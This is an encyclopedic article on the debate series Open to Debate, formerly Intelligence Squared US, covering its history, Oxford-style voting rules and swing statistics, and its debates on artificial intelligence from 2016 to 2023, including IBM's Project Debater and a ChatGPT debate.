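# Open to Debate (formerly Intelligence Squared US) and its debates on artificial intelligence

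## How the series began, how its debates work and whom it reaches

Open to Debate is an American nonprofit media organisation that stages debates on public questions and distributes them by radio, podcast and online video. It began in New York in 2006 as Intelligence Squared US and took its present name in April 2023. In its best-known format, two sides argue for and against a statement, called the motion, and the audience votes on it before and after hearing them. Motions have ranged from nuclear policy to college football. In March 2016, the series first asked an audience whether to trust artificial intelligence. AI has since become a regular subject, with debates on chip exports, weapons, jobs and dating a chatbot.

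### Founding, people and money

Robert Rosenkranz, an investor and philanthropist who then ran the insurance company Delphi Financial Group, founded the series. He had long given money to conservative think tanks, and he suggested to people at two of them, the Manhattan Institute and the American Enterprise Institute, that they hold debates with opponents. According to Konigsberg (2007), in the New York Times profile *A Hobby That's Part Party, Part Debate, All Intellect*, they always replied that giving the other side a forum was "not our mission in life" and that nobody smart was on that side anyway. John Donvan, the series' moderator, described a broader motive in a 2026 WNYC radio interview, *Featuring 'Open to Debate'*. He said Rosenkranz thought public discourse had become polarized and hoped that people who heard both sides argue in good faith would at least see that their opponents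 had reasons. Donvan added that he could not say society was any better for the debates 20 years later.

The series was modelled on Intelligence Squared, a London events company that the media entrepreneurs Jeremy O'Grady and John Gordon founded in 2002. Rosenkranz's wife, the curator Alexandra Munroe, had given him a consultant's report on debate programmes as a birthday present, and the couple's search led them to the company. O'Keefe (2007) reported in *Intelligence Squared* that Rosenkranz bought the American rights and hired Dana Wolfe, a former producer of ABC's *Nightline*, to run the new series. The American series has been an independent organisation from the start. The London company still trades as Intelligence Squared and now mostly holds talks and interviews. Its events on AI are not part of the American series.

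The NPR presenter Robert Siegel moderated the first debate, on the motion "We must tolerate a nuclear Iran", on September 27, 2006, according to The Atlas Society's *The Bright Idea* (2010). The legal journalist Jeffrey Toobin and the WNYC host Brian Lehrer also moderated early debates. Donvan, a correspondent for ABC News, took over in 2008 and is still the chief moderator, though guests sometimes moderate instead.

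Rosenkranz remains chairman. The other trustees listed in Open to Debate's *About Us* include Munroe, the political risk analyst Ian Bremmer, the trade lawyer Merit Janow and an executive of the Manhattan Institute. Lia Matthow, previously the head of content, became chief executive in January 2026. Several trustees are also listed as individual donors, and the institutional donors include the MacArthur Foundation and Rosenkranz's own foundation. Open to Debate stages many events with universities and other institutions. Its partnership with the SNF Agora Institute at Johns Hopkins University produces the live debates known as the Hopkins Forum.

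The organisation is small. It took in $2.92 million and spent $3 million in 2023, according to ProPublica's *Open To Debate Foundation*, a summary of its tax filings. Civic Intelligence, a site that also compiles tax filings, lists revenue of $4.46 million and expenses of $3.82 million for 2024. Much of the money still comes from the founder. Kindora's *Rosenkranz Foundation Inc* records a $2.7 million gift to Open to Debate in 2025, equal to about three fifths of the organisation's 2024 revenue.

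### An evening in five steps

In an Oxford-style debate, named after the student debates of the Oxford Union, two teams compete in timed rounds. In the series' first years, each side had three speakers, with eight minutes each for an opening statement. Later, each side usually had two speakers, with seven minutes each. Rosenkranz has helped word the motions.

The audience votes before the debate begins. At *Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the March 2016 debate, every seat had a keypad, and Donvan, the moderator, told people to press 1 if they were for the motion, 2 if they were against it and 3 if they were undecided. The speakers then give uninterrupted opening statements, alternating between the sides. In the second round, which lasts about half an hour, the debaters answer one another, the moderator and the audience. Audience members must ask an actual question in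 less than 30 seconds, and they may applaud but not boo. Each debater then has two minutes for a closing statement. The audience votes again, and Donvan reads out both sets of figures a minute or two later.

The live vote among people in the hall decides the winner. The series has also let people vote on its website, but it counts those votes separately. For some years after 2020 the series mostly held debates without a vote, but it has since brought the vote back.

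### The winning rule

The winner is the side whose share of the vote rises by more percentage points between the first vote and the second, regardless of its final share. This change is called the swing.

The side that gains more percentage points between the opening and closing votes wins, even if most of the audience still votes for its opponents. This happened in April 2013, when the series debated whether the Republican Party "must seize the center or die". The "for" side went from 63 to 65 percent and the "against" side from 14 to 28, so "against" won with a gain of 14 points to 2.

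The rule exists because, if the final share decided the winner, the side that the audience already liked would usually win, whatever anybody said on stage. *Winning a Debate*, a statistical analysis of 88 of the series' debates, recounted the results by final share and found this pattern.

### What a swing can and cannot measure

Drutman (2016), in *How to win at Intelligence Squared US*, examined all 119 debates that the series had held by then. Audiences shifted toward the winner by an average of 10.3 points, measured by each side's share of the vote with undecided voters excluded. Debates on science and technology had the largest median shift, 15.3 points, and debates on politics the smallest, 7.6. Drutman attributes the difference to people knowing less about technical subjects when they arrive and being unable to fall back on their party's position. A large swing in a debate on AI is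 therefore less surprising than the same swing in a debate on taxes.

It is harder to tell why audience members changed their minds or whom they represent. They chose to attend, and in the early years paid $40 to do so. Wolfe described them as people who "read the newspapers". Their vote is therefore not a poll of the public. The debates also have no comparison group, such as similar people who spent the evening reading about the subject, so the swing could come from the arguments or simply from thinking about the question for 90 minutes. The second vote comes straight after the closing statements, so it records a first reaction, which may not last.

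The starting position also matters. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Refuse To Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson charted the results of the first 27 debates and found that the side with less initial support almost always gained. That alone proves little, because the undecided vote usually shrinks and both sides can gain from it. But in Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009), Alex Tabarrok, another economist, found the same tendency when counting only decided voters. He reasoned that if the teams are evenly matched on average, an audience that starts split 30 to 70 should on average end that way, but the minority side tended to grow.

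Simple arithmetic could produce this. If a tenth of each side's supporters switch, a side with 70 loses 7 and gains 3 from the other side's 30, so the vote moves toward an even split even though both teams were equally persuasive. Bryan Caplan, who won a before-and-after vote in a debate on immigration, went further in Bet On It's *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, arguing that if you defend a position that nobody holds at the start, "you cannot lose". Such a side has no supporters to lose, but the claim is a little too strong, since the other side can still win by gaining undecided voters.

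*Winning a Debate* found no clear relationship between starting support and the result when both sides began with roughly 20 to 50 percent. In seven debates the "for" side began with at least 60 percent, and it lost six of them. Seven debates is a very small sample, however, and dominant "against" sides showed no such trend. In Drutman's larger set, popular positions tended to lose ground in debates on science and technology, while starting support made much less difference in politics and economics. The first vote therefore deserves as much attention as the second in debates about AI.

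Some people may also misreport their views in the first vote. Tabarrok suspected that many "undecided" voters had already made up their minds. Before a debate on whether it is wrong to pay for sex, about 30 percent of the audience called itself undecided, and Tabarrok found it hard to believe that so many adults had reached no view in ten years and then formed one that night. Some may have said they were undecided out of politeness, to give both sides a hearing. Others may have voted tactically, since a person can add to a side's swing by voting against it first and for it afterwards. Gene Epstein, who runs a similar contest at the Soho Forum, discusses this in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*. He thinks that most people vote honestly and that the cheats on the two sides tend to cancel out, but he still regards any margin under 5 percent as a tie.

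A swing is a net figure, so it can hide many changes of mind. Since 2012 the series has recorded how individual voters moved. In a June 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, the "for" side fell from 57 to 56 percent while "against" rose from 25 to 35 and won. But 44 percent of those who began "against" switched to "for", and 26 percent of those who began "for" switched the other way. These groups made up about 11 and 15 percent of the whole audience, so about a quarter of the audience changed sides although the "for" total fell by only one point.

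By those proportions "for" was the more persuasive team, since it also won more of the undecided. It lost because it had fewer people left to convert. *Winning a Debate* found six debates among the 88 in which the two scoring methods gave opposite winners. The proportional score is also biased, because it favours sides that start out popular. Rosenkranz told Drutman that after debates he often meets people who voted the same way twice but came away thinking better of the other side, a change that neither method measures.

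### What winning sides did

The transcripts can also be used to study whether winners argue differently from losers. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied 108 of the series' debates, held between September 2006 and September 2015. The debaters spoke about 12,800 words per debate on average.

The researchers first identified each side's "talking points", the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from the other side's, excluding common words. In a debate on whether millennials "don't stand a chance", the "for" side's talking points included "debt" and "boomer", while the "against" side's included "volunteer" and "engage". The researchers then measured how much of each team's later speech consisted of its own talking points and how much consisted of its opponents'. During the discussion, both teams used their own talking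 points less and the other side's more. Eventual winners reduced their use of their own somewhat more than losers did, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

A clearer result came from "discussion points", words that a debater introduced during the discussion and that the opponents then used at least twice. There were about ten per debate. Winners took up more of their opponents' discussion points than losers did (p < 0.01), mostly to attack them. Three readers checked a sample of 50 and judged that the opponents were challenging the point in 26 cases and supporting it in 7. Another 4 were unclear, and 13 were not valid discussion points, often because the two sides used the same word for different ideas.

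The researchers also tried to predict the winner of each debate with a statistical model fitted to all the others. The model was right 63 percent of the time when it used measures of how ideas passed between the teams, and 65 percent when it used only the most informative measures. With counts of laughter and applause, it was right 60 percent of the time, but with the number of words each side spoke or the vocabulary of the debate, it did no better than chance.

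So a team that answers its opponents seems to do better than one that repeats its opening speech. The evidence is modest, because 65 percent is not far above 50 and the study shows a correlation, not that answering opponents wins votes. Zhang and colleagues treated the before-and-after vote as setting aside what the audience already thought, and did not test a model that used the first vote. Since the side that starts with less support has an advantage, a rule that always picked that side might have done about as well.

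### Reach, and how many debates there have been

Open to Debate produces a weekly one-hour programme. By its own count, more than 330 NPR stations broadcast it as of early 2026. In New York, WNYC carries it on Saturdays at 6 pm. The debates are also on YouTube, Spotify and Apple Podcasts, and in December 2025 the organisation opened a page on the newsletter platform Substack.

A station count measures the programme's potential reach, not how many people listen. In early 2007 O'Keefe wrote that NPR was distributing the programme to 820 member stations, but a few years later The Atlas Society reported that more than 150 aired it. The same article gives a figure of 65,000 downloads a month, but that dates from about 2009 and is no guide to the current audience. More recently, Matthow's staff biography claims "over 24 million online engagements" for a debate on Israel and Gaza. It does not define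 an engagement. On social media the word commonly covers likes, shares and comments, so the figure can't be taken to mean that 24 million people watched the debate.

Sources also differ on the number of debates. One common figure is more than 200 live debates since 2006, while Donvan told WNYC in 2026 that the series was "approaching 400". This is most likely because the smaller number covers only events with an audience in the room, while the larger one also includes debates recorded remotely or in a studio. Matthow's biography mentions 45 debates and forums in one recent year, 17 of them live. The number of ties is uncertain too. Donvan told the March 2016 audience that there had been only one in more than 100 debates, whereas Zhang and colleagues, working from the published results up to September 2015, excluded three ties.

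## The first AI debates, 2016 to 2019, and a debate against a machine

The March 2016 debate took place at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in New York, on the day that AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in the first of five games of Go. According to Open to Debate's transcript, Rosenkranz opened the evening by saying that he had paid a group of computer scientists for four or five years to build a system that could outperform the stock market. The system beat the averages by only half to three quarters of a percentage point, too little to build a business on. But the group of six did better than firms with hundreds of analysts and traders. Rosenkranz concluded that AI was hard to get right but could still replace highly educated workers.

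The motion was "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". Jaron Lanier and Andrew Keen argued for it. Lanier was a computer scientist at Microsoft Research and a pioneer of virtual reality, and Keen was an internet entrepreneur and the author of *The Internet Is Not the Answer*. James Hughes and Martine Rothblatt argued against it. Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist, is a transhumanist, someone who hopes people will use technology to become smarter, happier and longer-lived. Rothblatt, who founded Sirius satellite radio and a biotechnology company, had commissioned a robot copy of her wife and expected it to become conscious one day.

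### Two meanings of "promise"

Lanier builds AI algorithms himself, and he and his friends had sold a machine-vision company to Google. He said it would be "crazy" to argue that the engineering wasn't valuable, since nobody would know about climate change without networks of sensors and the software that interprets them. But he objected to the story that engineers are creating minds, because nobody can yet define a thought scientifically. An engineer who sets out to make a machine "intelligent" therefore has no baseline and can only test whether the machine works. If a drone kills the wrong people, he argued, it makes no difference whether its algorithm chose badly or malfunctioned. He asked for a separation of church and state, in which people may believe what they like about conscious machines but powerful technology companies do not adopt such beliefs on everyone's behalf.

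Lanier's other main point was that AI relies on unpaid human work. He said translation software depends on examples taken from millions of translators without their knowledge. AlphaGo had similarly learned from people's games, and Scientific American's *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?* said it used 30 million human moves. Lanier called pretending that such a program is a free-standing mind "premature mystery reduction". The pretence does economic harm by making the people who supply the examples look unnecessary. He wanted companies to pay them.

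The Go example was soon outdated. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate its own practice. Translation has no such clear measure of success, so Lanier's argument holds up better there.

Keen was more concerned with ownership. He said the internet was supposed to bring equality but had produced new elites, and the same few companies were now investing billions in AI. Google's search algorithm gathered everyone's knowledge, he said, and the company paid them nothing for it. Rothblatt answered that Google's power would fade as IBM's had, and that millions of independent programmers would build AI from open-source software.

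She also defined "promise" more ambitiously than anyone else that night, as the replication of the human mind. She argued that engineers could do this without copying the brain's structure, just as aeroplanes fly without copying birds. She imagined a "mental wheelchair" for people with dementia, which would recognise their relatives and speak for them. She expected AI to be friendly because people would choose friendly AI, as they choose stoves that do not explode. That argument works best for faults that buyers can see and that hurt them, and is weaker when a product serves its owner well but harms somebody else.

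Hughes defined AI so broadly that it included laws, universities and banking systems, because they store and extend human intelligence. He granted that armies, advertisers and totalitarian governments would also use AI. He argued that politics would determine whether the benefits were shared, and that pessimism in democracies would not stop China or North Korea from developing the technology.

The two sides therefore defended claims that did not quite conflict. In his closing statement, Keen told the audience they were judging his opponents' ideology, not AI's potential. Someone who liked AI and expected it to be useful could still vote for the motion.

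### Jobs and existential risk in 2016

Hughes had argued for a decade that machines would eventually do every job better than people, and he welcomed the prospect. He thought governments could respond with a basic income, as they had responded to industrialisation with pensions and public health care. Rothblatt thought mass unemployment would not happen, because displaced farmers had found other work and coding was "the new carpentry". Keen pointed out that his opponents contradicted each other. Hughes replied that he wanted to abolish wage labour and that people would still have occupations, as aristocrats once did.

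Lanier objected to basic income even though he expected people to find new things to do. He argued that it would treat people as useless while companies kept using their work, and that the agency distributing the money would attract corruption. Keen doubted that any government would have the funds or the political will. When he challenged Rothblatt to name economists who were not worried about jobs, she named none and said that economists had repeatedly been wrong.

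Existential risk came up mostly in the audience questions. Donvan cited the entrepreneur Elon Musk's remark that AI developers were "summoning the demon", and Keen mentioned Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book had influenced Musk. Keen thought it absurd to expect conscious, hostile robots within five or ten years. He did not rule the scenario out, but considered it a distraction from jobs and ownership. Hughes agreed that a catastrophe was "currently remote" and recommended practical precautions, such as resilient computer systems and the ability to switch off parts of the internet. Lanier said, half-joking, that a workshop could write the code for self-replicating armed drones in a week, and argued that such drones would be dangerous whether or not they were intelligent.

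No debater argued that AI was likely to wipe out humanity, so the vote that followed was not a verdict on that question.

### A 29-point swing and a confusing motion

In the live vote, the "for" side rose from 30 to 59 percent, "against" fell from 41 to 30 percent, and the undecided share fell from 29 to 11 percent. If the same people voted both times, at least 29 percent of all voters changed position, and at least 11 percent of all voters left the "against" side.

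With undecided voters excluded, the "for" share rose 24 points, from 42 to 66 percent, well above the median swing Drutman found for debates on science and technology.

VICE's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence* described its reporter's own change of vote. She had written about future technology before and thought she knew enough to vote against the motion, but she no longer believed that AI would save the world "in any meaningful way". That view is close to Lanier's argument and far from a fear of AI. Online voters, by contrast, opposed the motion, 87 to 57. There were only 144 online votes, and VICE gave no earlier online count, so the online audience may have liked AI more from the start.

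An attendee who wrote about the debate for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) blamed the wording for some of the swing. The motion contained a negative, so people who distrusted AI had to vote "for". The attendee suggested that some of them may have voted "against" at first and worked out the right key by the end. The attendee was not neutral, since Hughes ran the institute and the attendee thought Hughes's side had argued better. But such confusion was possible, and Donvan had foreseen it. Before the first vote, he told people to "be careful because it's got a negative in it", though his explanation of the second key, "don't Don't or Trust", may have been hard to follow. He explained the positions again when he introduced Hughes and Rothblatt, and repeated the warning before the second vote.

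Confusion about the motion could have produced the swing only if many more distrustful people than trusting ones misread it in the first vote. If a tenth of each camp had pressed the wrong key in that vote, the errors would have partly offset each other, and the true lead for trusting AI would have been larger than the 11 points that Donvan announced. If those people had then voted correctly the second time, the debate would have moved more people than the figures show. Nobody checked for such errors, and a positively worded motion would have avoided the problem.

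### Automation and democracy, 2018

Keen returned on May 14, 2018, for "Automation Will Crash Democracy", this time on the optimistic side. He had mocked Rothblatt in 2016 for comparing AI to the printing press, but he now told the audience at Hunter College in New York that people had always feared new machines and had always coped. His partner was Alina Polyakova, a Brookings Institution fellow who studied European politics. Ian Bremmer, a political risk analyst and now a trustee of the series, argued for the motion with Yascha Mounk, a lecturer on government at Harvard.

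According to Open to Debate's (2018) transcript, Bremmer argued that American wages had been flat for 40 years despite low unemployment, and he saw no sign that politicians could help the workers whom automation would displace in the next recession. He also worried that companies now made money by using algorithms to feed people ever more extreme material, whereas the early internet had let people discover that their governments were corrupt. In China, by contrast, he said the state used the same technology to steer people back to the mainstream.

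Mounk's case depended on machines matching the general intelligence of an average person. If they did, he said, most people might be unable to find work. He then applied a simple model from political science, in which democracy survives when elites find it easier to tolerate than to suppress. Mass unemployment would make democracy harder to tolerate, because more voters would demand a share of the wealth. Robots would make it easier to suppress, because elites would no longer need citizens as soldiers, guards or skilled workers.

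Keen focused on the word "will". He quoted Bremmer, who had written in his own book that it was too early to know whether technology would destroy more jobs than it created. He also said that the democratic decline in Poland, Hungary and Turkey had nothing to do with AI. Polyakova argued that democracies adapt better than dictatorships, citing the expansion of public education in the United States during industrialisation. She also expected ageing Western countries to run short of workers rather than jobs.

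Her historical example did not really answer Mounk, who was describing machines that could do both the old jobs and the new ones. But his whole argument depended on the assumption that such machines would exist. After the closing statements he said he did not know whether they would arrive in the audience's lifetime, and that without them automation would look much more like earlier waves and be "quite a lot more manageable".

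During the questions, a man named Doug told Keen that he had voted for Keen's side but now found Bremmer convincing, and asked Keen to "save" him. Donvan announced that support for the motion had risen from 25 to 45 percent, while opposition had fallen from 49 to 47 percent. Bremmer and Mounk won because their side gained more percentage points, although slightly more people still disagreed with them. Online support for the motion also rose, from 46 to 62 percent, according to MediaPost's *Will Automation Disrupt Democracy?* (2018).

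The table on the debate's own page has slightly different live figures, with "for" rising from 28 to 43 percent and "against" from 47 to 48. It may include only people who voted both times. It also records where individual voters started and finished, here as percentages of the whole audience:

| First vote | Ended "for" | Ended "against" | Ended undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (28) | 18 | 8 | 2 |
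| Against (47) | 14 | 30 | 3 |
| Undecided (25) | 11 | 9 | 5 |

About 47 percent of the audience changed position, far more than the net swing. The two teams were almost equally persuasive. About 30 percent of those who began "against" switched to "for", and about 29 percent of those who began "for" switched the other way. The undecided split 11 to 9. Bremmer and Mounk gained from the switching mainly because their opponents started with more supporters.

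### Driverless cars, 2019

The series held a narrower debate, "All Hail the Driverless Car", with the Manhattan Institute's Adam Smith Society on April 13, 2019, according to an announcement by Shore Fire Media. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, argued for the motion with Amitai Bin-Nun, who worked on autonomous vehicles at the energy policy group Securing America's Future Energy. Their opponents were Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, and Ashley Nunes, a transport researcher at MIT and Harvard Law School.

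The supporters expected driverless cars to reduce accidents and congestion and make travel easier for elderly and disabled people. Urmson called the technology one of the most transformative of the audience's lifetimes, and Bin-Nun warned that public misunderstanding could delay it. MPR News' *Intelligence Squared debate* (2019) summarises the arguments but does not give the vote. In its account, Broussard asked who was saying that the cars would make the world safer and how much those people stood to earn. Nunes said that poor Americans had the most to gain from the cars but, by his calculations, could not afford them. According to Open to Debate's *Do The Dangers Of Artificial Intelligence Outweigh Its Blessings?*, the two sceptics also raised the ethics of letting software make decisions when lives are at risk.

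Driverless cars were still mostly in testing then. Waymo, Google's sister company, now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but people still argue about how safe the cars are. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) set out two competing arguments, one from a neurosurgeon who called the cars a "public health breakthrough" in the New York Times. The blog's comment that the neurosurgeon's article "honestly sounds like it was paid for by Waymo" echoes Broussard's question.

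The neurosurgeon noted that more than 39,000 Americans had died in crashes the previous year. Americans drive over three trillion miles a year, so that is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025. Human drivers would be expected to have about one fatal crash over that distance, which is far too few to compare death rates. Crashes that cause injuries are much more common, so the evidence on those is stronger.

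### Project Debater against Harish Natarajan

Two months before the driverless-car debate, on February 11, 2019, Donvan moderated a debate in San Francisco between Harish Natarajan and IBM's Project Debater. IBM had spent several years building the system, which the series' episode description, reproduced by LanguaTalk, calls the first AI system designed to debate people on complex topics. Natarajan had won the European debating championship in 2012 and reached the world final in 2016. Project Debater argued for the motion "We should subsidize preschool", and Natarajan argued against it. Both sides received the motion 15 minutes beforehand. Each had four minutes for an opening statement, four for a rebuttal and two for a closing statement.

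Project Debater assembled its speeches from existing material, unlike today's chatbots, which compose their answers word by word. IBM's researchers described its method in the journal *Nature* in 2021. The system held about 400 million newspaper articles, already divided into sentences. Given a motion, it searched for relevant sentences, and neural networks picked out those that made a claim or gave evidence and classified each by the side it supported. It also drew on general arguments that people had prepared for recurring themes, such as the risk that banning something will create a black market. It then removed duplicates, grouped the remaining material by theme and arranged it into a speech.

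To prepare its rebuttal, the system listed claims that Natarajan might make and found possible replies. As he spoke, it converted his speech to text, checked which of those claims he had made and answered them. Nearly all of its material was therefore human writing that it had selected and rearranged, much as Lanier had described AI three years earlier.

The machine cited research on the benefits of preschool, especially for poor children. Natarajan did not dispute that preschool was good, but he questioned whether it was the best use of limited public money. He argued that much of the subsidy would go to middle-class parents who would have paid anyway, and that some poor families would still be unable to afford a place.

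Before the debate 79 percent of the audience supported the subsidy and 13 percent opposed it. Afterwards 62 percent supported it and 30 percent opposed it, so Natarajan won with a swing of 17 points. But 58 percent said Project Debater had better enriched their knowledge of the subject, while 20 percent chose Natarajan.

The swing is weak evidence that Natarajan was the more persuasive debater, because he started with so few supporters. If 26 percent of each side had switched to the other, the machine would have lost about 20 points and gained about 3, which accounts for the whole 17-point swing. In the 2018 debate on automation, nearly 30 percent of each side switched. Nobody published the same breakdown for Project Debater, so its audience may have been less likely to switch. The question about knowledge does not depend on starting support, but it does not measure persuasion either, since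 a speaker can teach people a lot about preschool without changing their minds about who should pay for it.

Salvi and colleagues (2025) later compared machines and people more directly in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 in short written exchanges, and measured their agreement with the motion before and after. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 percent of the comparisons that were not ties. Without those facts, it did about as well as people did. However, the human debaters were ordinary volunteers rather than debate champions.

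*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, so the informative style that earned Project Debater its 58 percent can also change minds. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

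## Debates from 2020 to 2024: a new name, ChatGPT and no audience vote

Intelligence Squared US moved its debates online in 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. With no live audience, it also tried dropping the vote. In the WNYC interview, from May 2026, Donvan said there had been "some arguments" for doing without one, but the organisers missed the data and the friction between debaters competing for votes. He said that much of the time "up to a third" of an audience would change its mind, which suggested to him that people were listening. The series has since restored the vote.

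When it announced its new name, Open to Debate (2023) made a stronger claim, that on average 32 percent of the audience had changed their mind "from one side to the other". On the jobs site Idealist, it says only that 32 percent change their minds, which could include people who began or ended undecided. At the 2018 automation debate, about 22 percent of the audience switched sides, less than half of everyone who changed position. About a quarter switched sides at that year's debate on safe spaces. Two debates are too few to establish an average, but they make the Idealist wording more plausible. Since the series held few votes after 2020, the 32 percent figure must mostly describe audiences from before the pandemic.

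The series also tried looser formats. In "Agree to Disagree", two guests each give a short answer to a question, then discuss it with Donvan, with no closing statements. In "Unresolved", up to five people debate several related motions and can take a different side on each. In December 2023, Open to Debate's *Newsletter* introduced a third format, "Mock Trial", which the series used for a Supreme Court case about the government and misinformation on social media.

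### "That's Debatable"

Intelligence Squared US continued to work with IBM after the Project Debater event. In October 2020, it began "That's Debatable", a series of three debates on Bloomberg Television. People around the world submitted more than 5,000 arguments online about the three topics. IBM's Watson software condensed them into key points, which the programme presented for the human debaters to discuss.

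This gave a remote audience some influence over the debate, though not over who won. The software's task was also more modest than debating a champion. Such a summary can show which points were raised by people who chose to write in, but not how many people overall agree with them or whether they are sound.

### Harm and good, September 2022

On September 2, 2022, Daron Acemoglu and Darrell West debated the question "Will Artificial Intelligence Do More Harm Than Good?" in an "Agree to Disagree" episode, which had no vote. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, answered yes, and West, director of governance studies at the Brookings Institution, answered no.

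Acemoglu started with the question of who controls AI, according to the transcript (Open to Debate, 2022). He said the technology runs on data, so it strengthens the companies and governments that already hold a lot of it. He thought they used AI mainly for advertising, surveillance and automation, and that all three would deepen inequality unless governments took measures to offset them.

Acemoglu's argument about work depended on a distinction between technology that takes over a worker's tasks and technology that gives the worker new ones. West had pointed out that mobile phones let farmers and fishermen in poor countries sell beyond their local markets. Acemoglu said the research on fishermen in Kerala, India, supported his own case, because the phones gave the fishermen better information and did not replace them. American companies, by contrast, had spent four decades using robots and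 software to remove tasks from factory and office workers. His research found that this was a major source of inequality and stagnant wages even before AI, and he expected AI to continue the trend.

West agreed that automation had cost jobs and that AI was "currently an engine for inequality", but he blamed public policy more than the technology. He said that some rich technology companies paid only 5 to 10 percent in corporate tax, and that the United States had become more equal between 1945 and the 1970s because of its tax and welfare policies. He wanted people to retrain at 30, 40, 50 and 60. He also thought regulation had begun to catch up. California had passed a strict privacy law, and since companies could not easily build one AI for California and another for Utah, a single large state could change their behaviour across the country.

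Both men therefore wanted policy to change, but they disagreed about how likely that was. West pointed to cars, which became safer once they had seat belts and airbags. Acemoglu replied that such adjustments had often been slow and painful. Medieval lords and religious authorities monopolised the new mills and charged peasants exorbitant prices to use them. During the British Industrial Revolution, textile workers' wages fell and their working days grew longer, and more than a hundred years passed before conditions began to improve. He added that taking such adjustments for granted makes them less likely.

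Acemoglu made the stronger argument in this exchange. Safer cars benefit almost everyone, whereas redistributing the gains from a technology means taking something from its owners, who are likely to resist. West's post-war example is more relevant because it concerns redistribution. But those reforms followed the Great Depression and a world war, which fits Acemoglu's view that such corrections often require major political change.

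They also agreed that social media was harming democracy. Acemoglu said that platforms earn money from advertising, so they promote whatever keeps people engaged, often sensational or extreme material. He added that the algorithms could be quite simple if they had enough data about how individuals react. West considered voter suppression, gerrymandering and the Electoral College more fundamental threats. He warned against "tech determinism", saying that people who blame technology for everything come to feel powerless. Acemoglu answered that he was blaming a business model, which people could change, though with great difficulty.

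How much the speakers agreed may help to explain why the organisers missed having an audience vote. At one point Acemoglu began an answer with "to make this less interesting", and then said he agreed with most of what West had just told the audience. The agreement probably made the discussion more candid, but it gave listeners less of a contest.

### What they got wrong about AI's limits

Donvan had also asked a language model from the AI company Anthropic the question, and he read out its answer. It listed benefits and risks and concluded that AI would "likely have a net positive impact" if people dealt with the risks. Acemoglu asked whether West had written it. The answer also mentioned existential risk and the problem of controlling advanced AI, but neither man discussed these until Donvan asked about Elon Musk's warnings near the end.

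West then said he was not worried at all about superintelligent machines, though people would need to be "maybe in 500 years." Acemoglu agreed "300%" and saw no feasible path from current AI to anything resembling superintelligence. Earlier he had said scientists thought human-level AI could happen in perhaps 200 years. He argued that talk of superintelligence distracted people from more relevant problems.

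West's reason was that AI systems had a single purpose, and that it was hard to build an algorithm that was good at ten or a hundred different things. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three months later, and general-purpose models now write software, interpret images and solve research problems in mathematics. Acemoglu had said that language models were "parroting" material from the web and were not close to human ability in most tasks. That was a poor guide to what the models would soon be able to do, whatever one thinks about machine understanding. Their progress removes the main reason the two men gave for ignoring the possibility of a takeover, though it does not show that one is likely.

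West did better on driverless cars. Donvan recalled panels in 2016 and 2017 that predicted large numbers of them by 2020. West expected them to spread over 10 to 20 years, starting with taxis, ride-sharing and trucks. Driverless taxis have since come before driverless family cars. Acemoglu's main economic forecast, that AI would not bring amazing productivity gains within 20 years, covers the period to 2042.

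### ChatGPT, February 2023

The series returned to nearly the same question on February 24, 2023, with "Will ChatGPT Do More Harm Than Good?" Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, answered yes, and Keith Teare, an entrepreneur who ran the investment company SignalRank, answered no, according to Open to Debate's *Will ChatGPT Do More Harm Than Good?* (2023). Maine Public's listing, *Intelligence Squared U.S.: Will ChatGPT Do More Harm Than Good?* (2023), shows that it carried the debate on March 15, still under the old name.

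Open to Debate's *Newsletter* advertised the debate with a letter signed "ChatGPT". The letter said that Marcus would warn about disinformation and racist and sexist language, and that Teare would argue that ChatGPT's ability to process large amounts of data could help with problems in healthcare and the environment. It invited people to ask themselves afterwards which side they were on, but did not mention a vote.

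A viewer transcribed about two minutes of the debate in a comment under the YouTube video from Open to Debate (2023). In it, Donvan asked Teare about Marcus's claim that ChatGPT threatened democracy. Teare replied that the claim assumed democracy was too weak to withstand a wide range of opinions, conspiracy theories and lies, all of which already existed. As an example, he said he had been a left-wing student activist and, according to an online conspiracy theory, had spent his whole career since then pursuing a revolution. He said ChatGPT had learned from people's good and bad writing, so human beings were the cause of the trouble.

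Donvan pointed out that this missed part of Marcus's argument, which was that ChatGPT sounds calm, logical and authoritative, so people may not realise they need to check its answers. Teare agreed. He said he would not use it for news analysis or an essay on Hobbes and Locke, but he thought people were clever enough to tell good uses from bad ones.

That concession weakened his case. A person who already knows the subject can spot a confident mistake, but people often turn to a chatbot because they don't know the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues later found a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy, which also gives Marcus some support, though Teare could reply that persuasion in an experiment falls well short of showing damage to a democracy.

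His advice about news is out of date, because ChatGPT could not search the web in February 2023 but now can, with links to its sources. Misplaced trust is still a problem, because chatbots still give false answers in a confident tone.

### Why the name changed

On April 11, 2023, Open to Debate (2023) announced that Intelligence Squared US would relaunch under that name. It attributed the change to a "more focused mission" to deal with historic levels of polarization and emphasized the word "open", meaning open to listening, disagreeing, learning and "the other side". The new name also made the series easier to distinguish from the London company.

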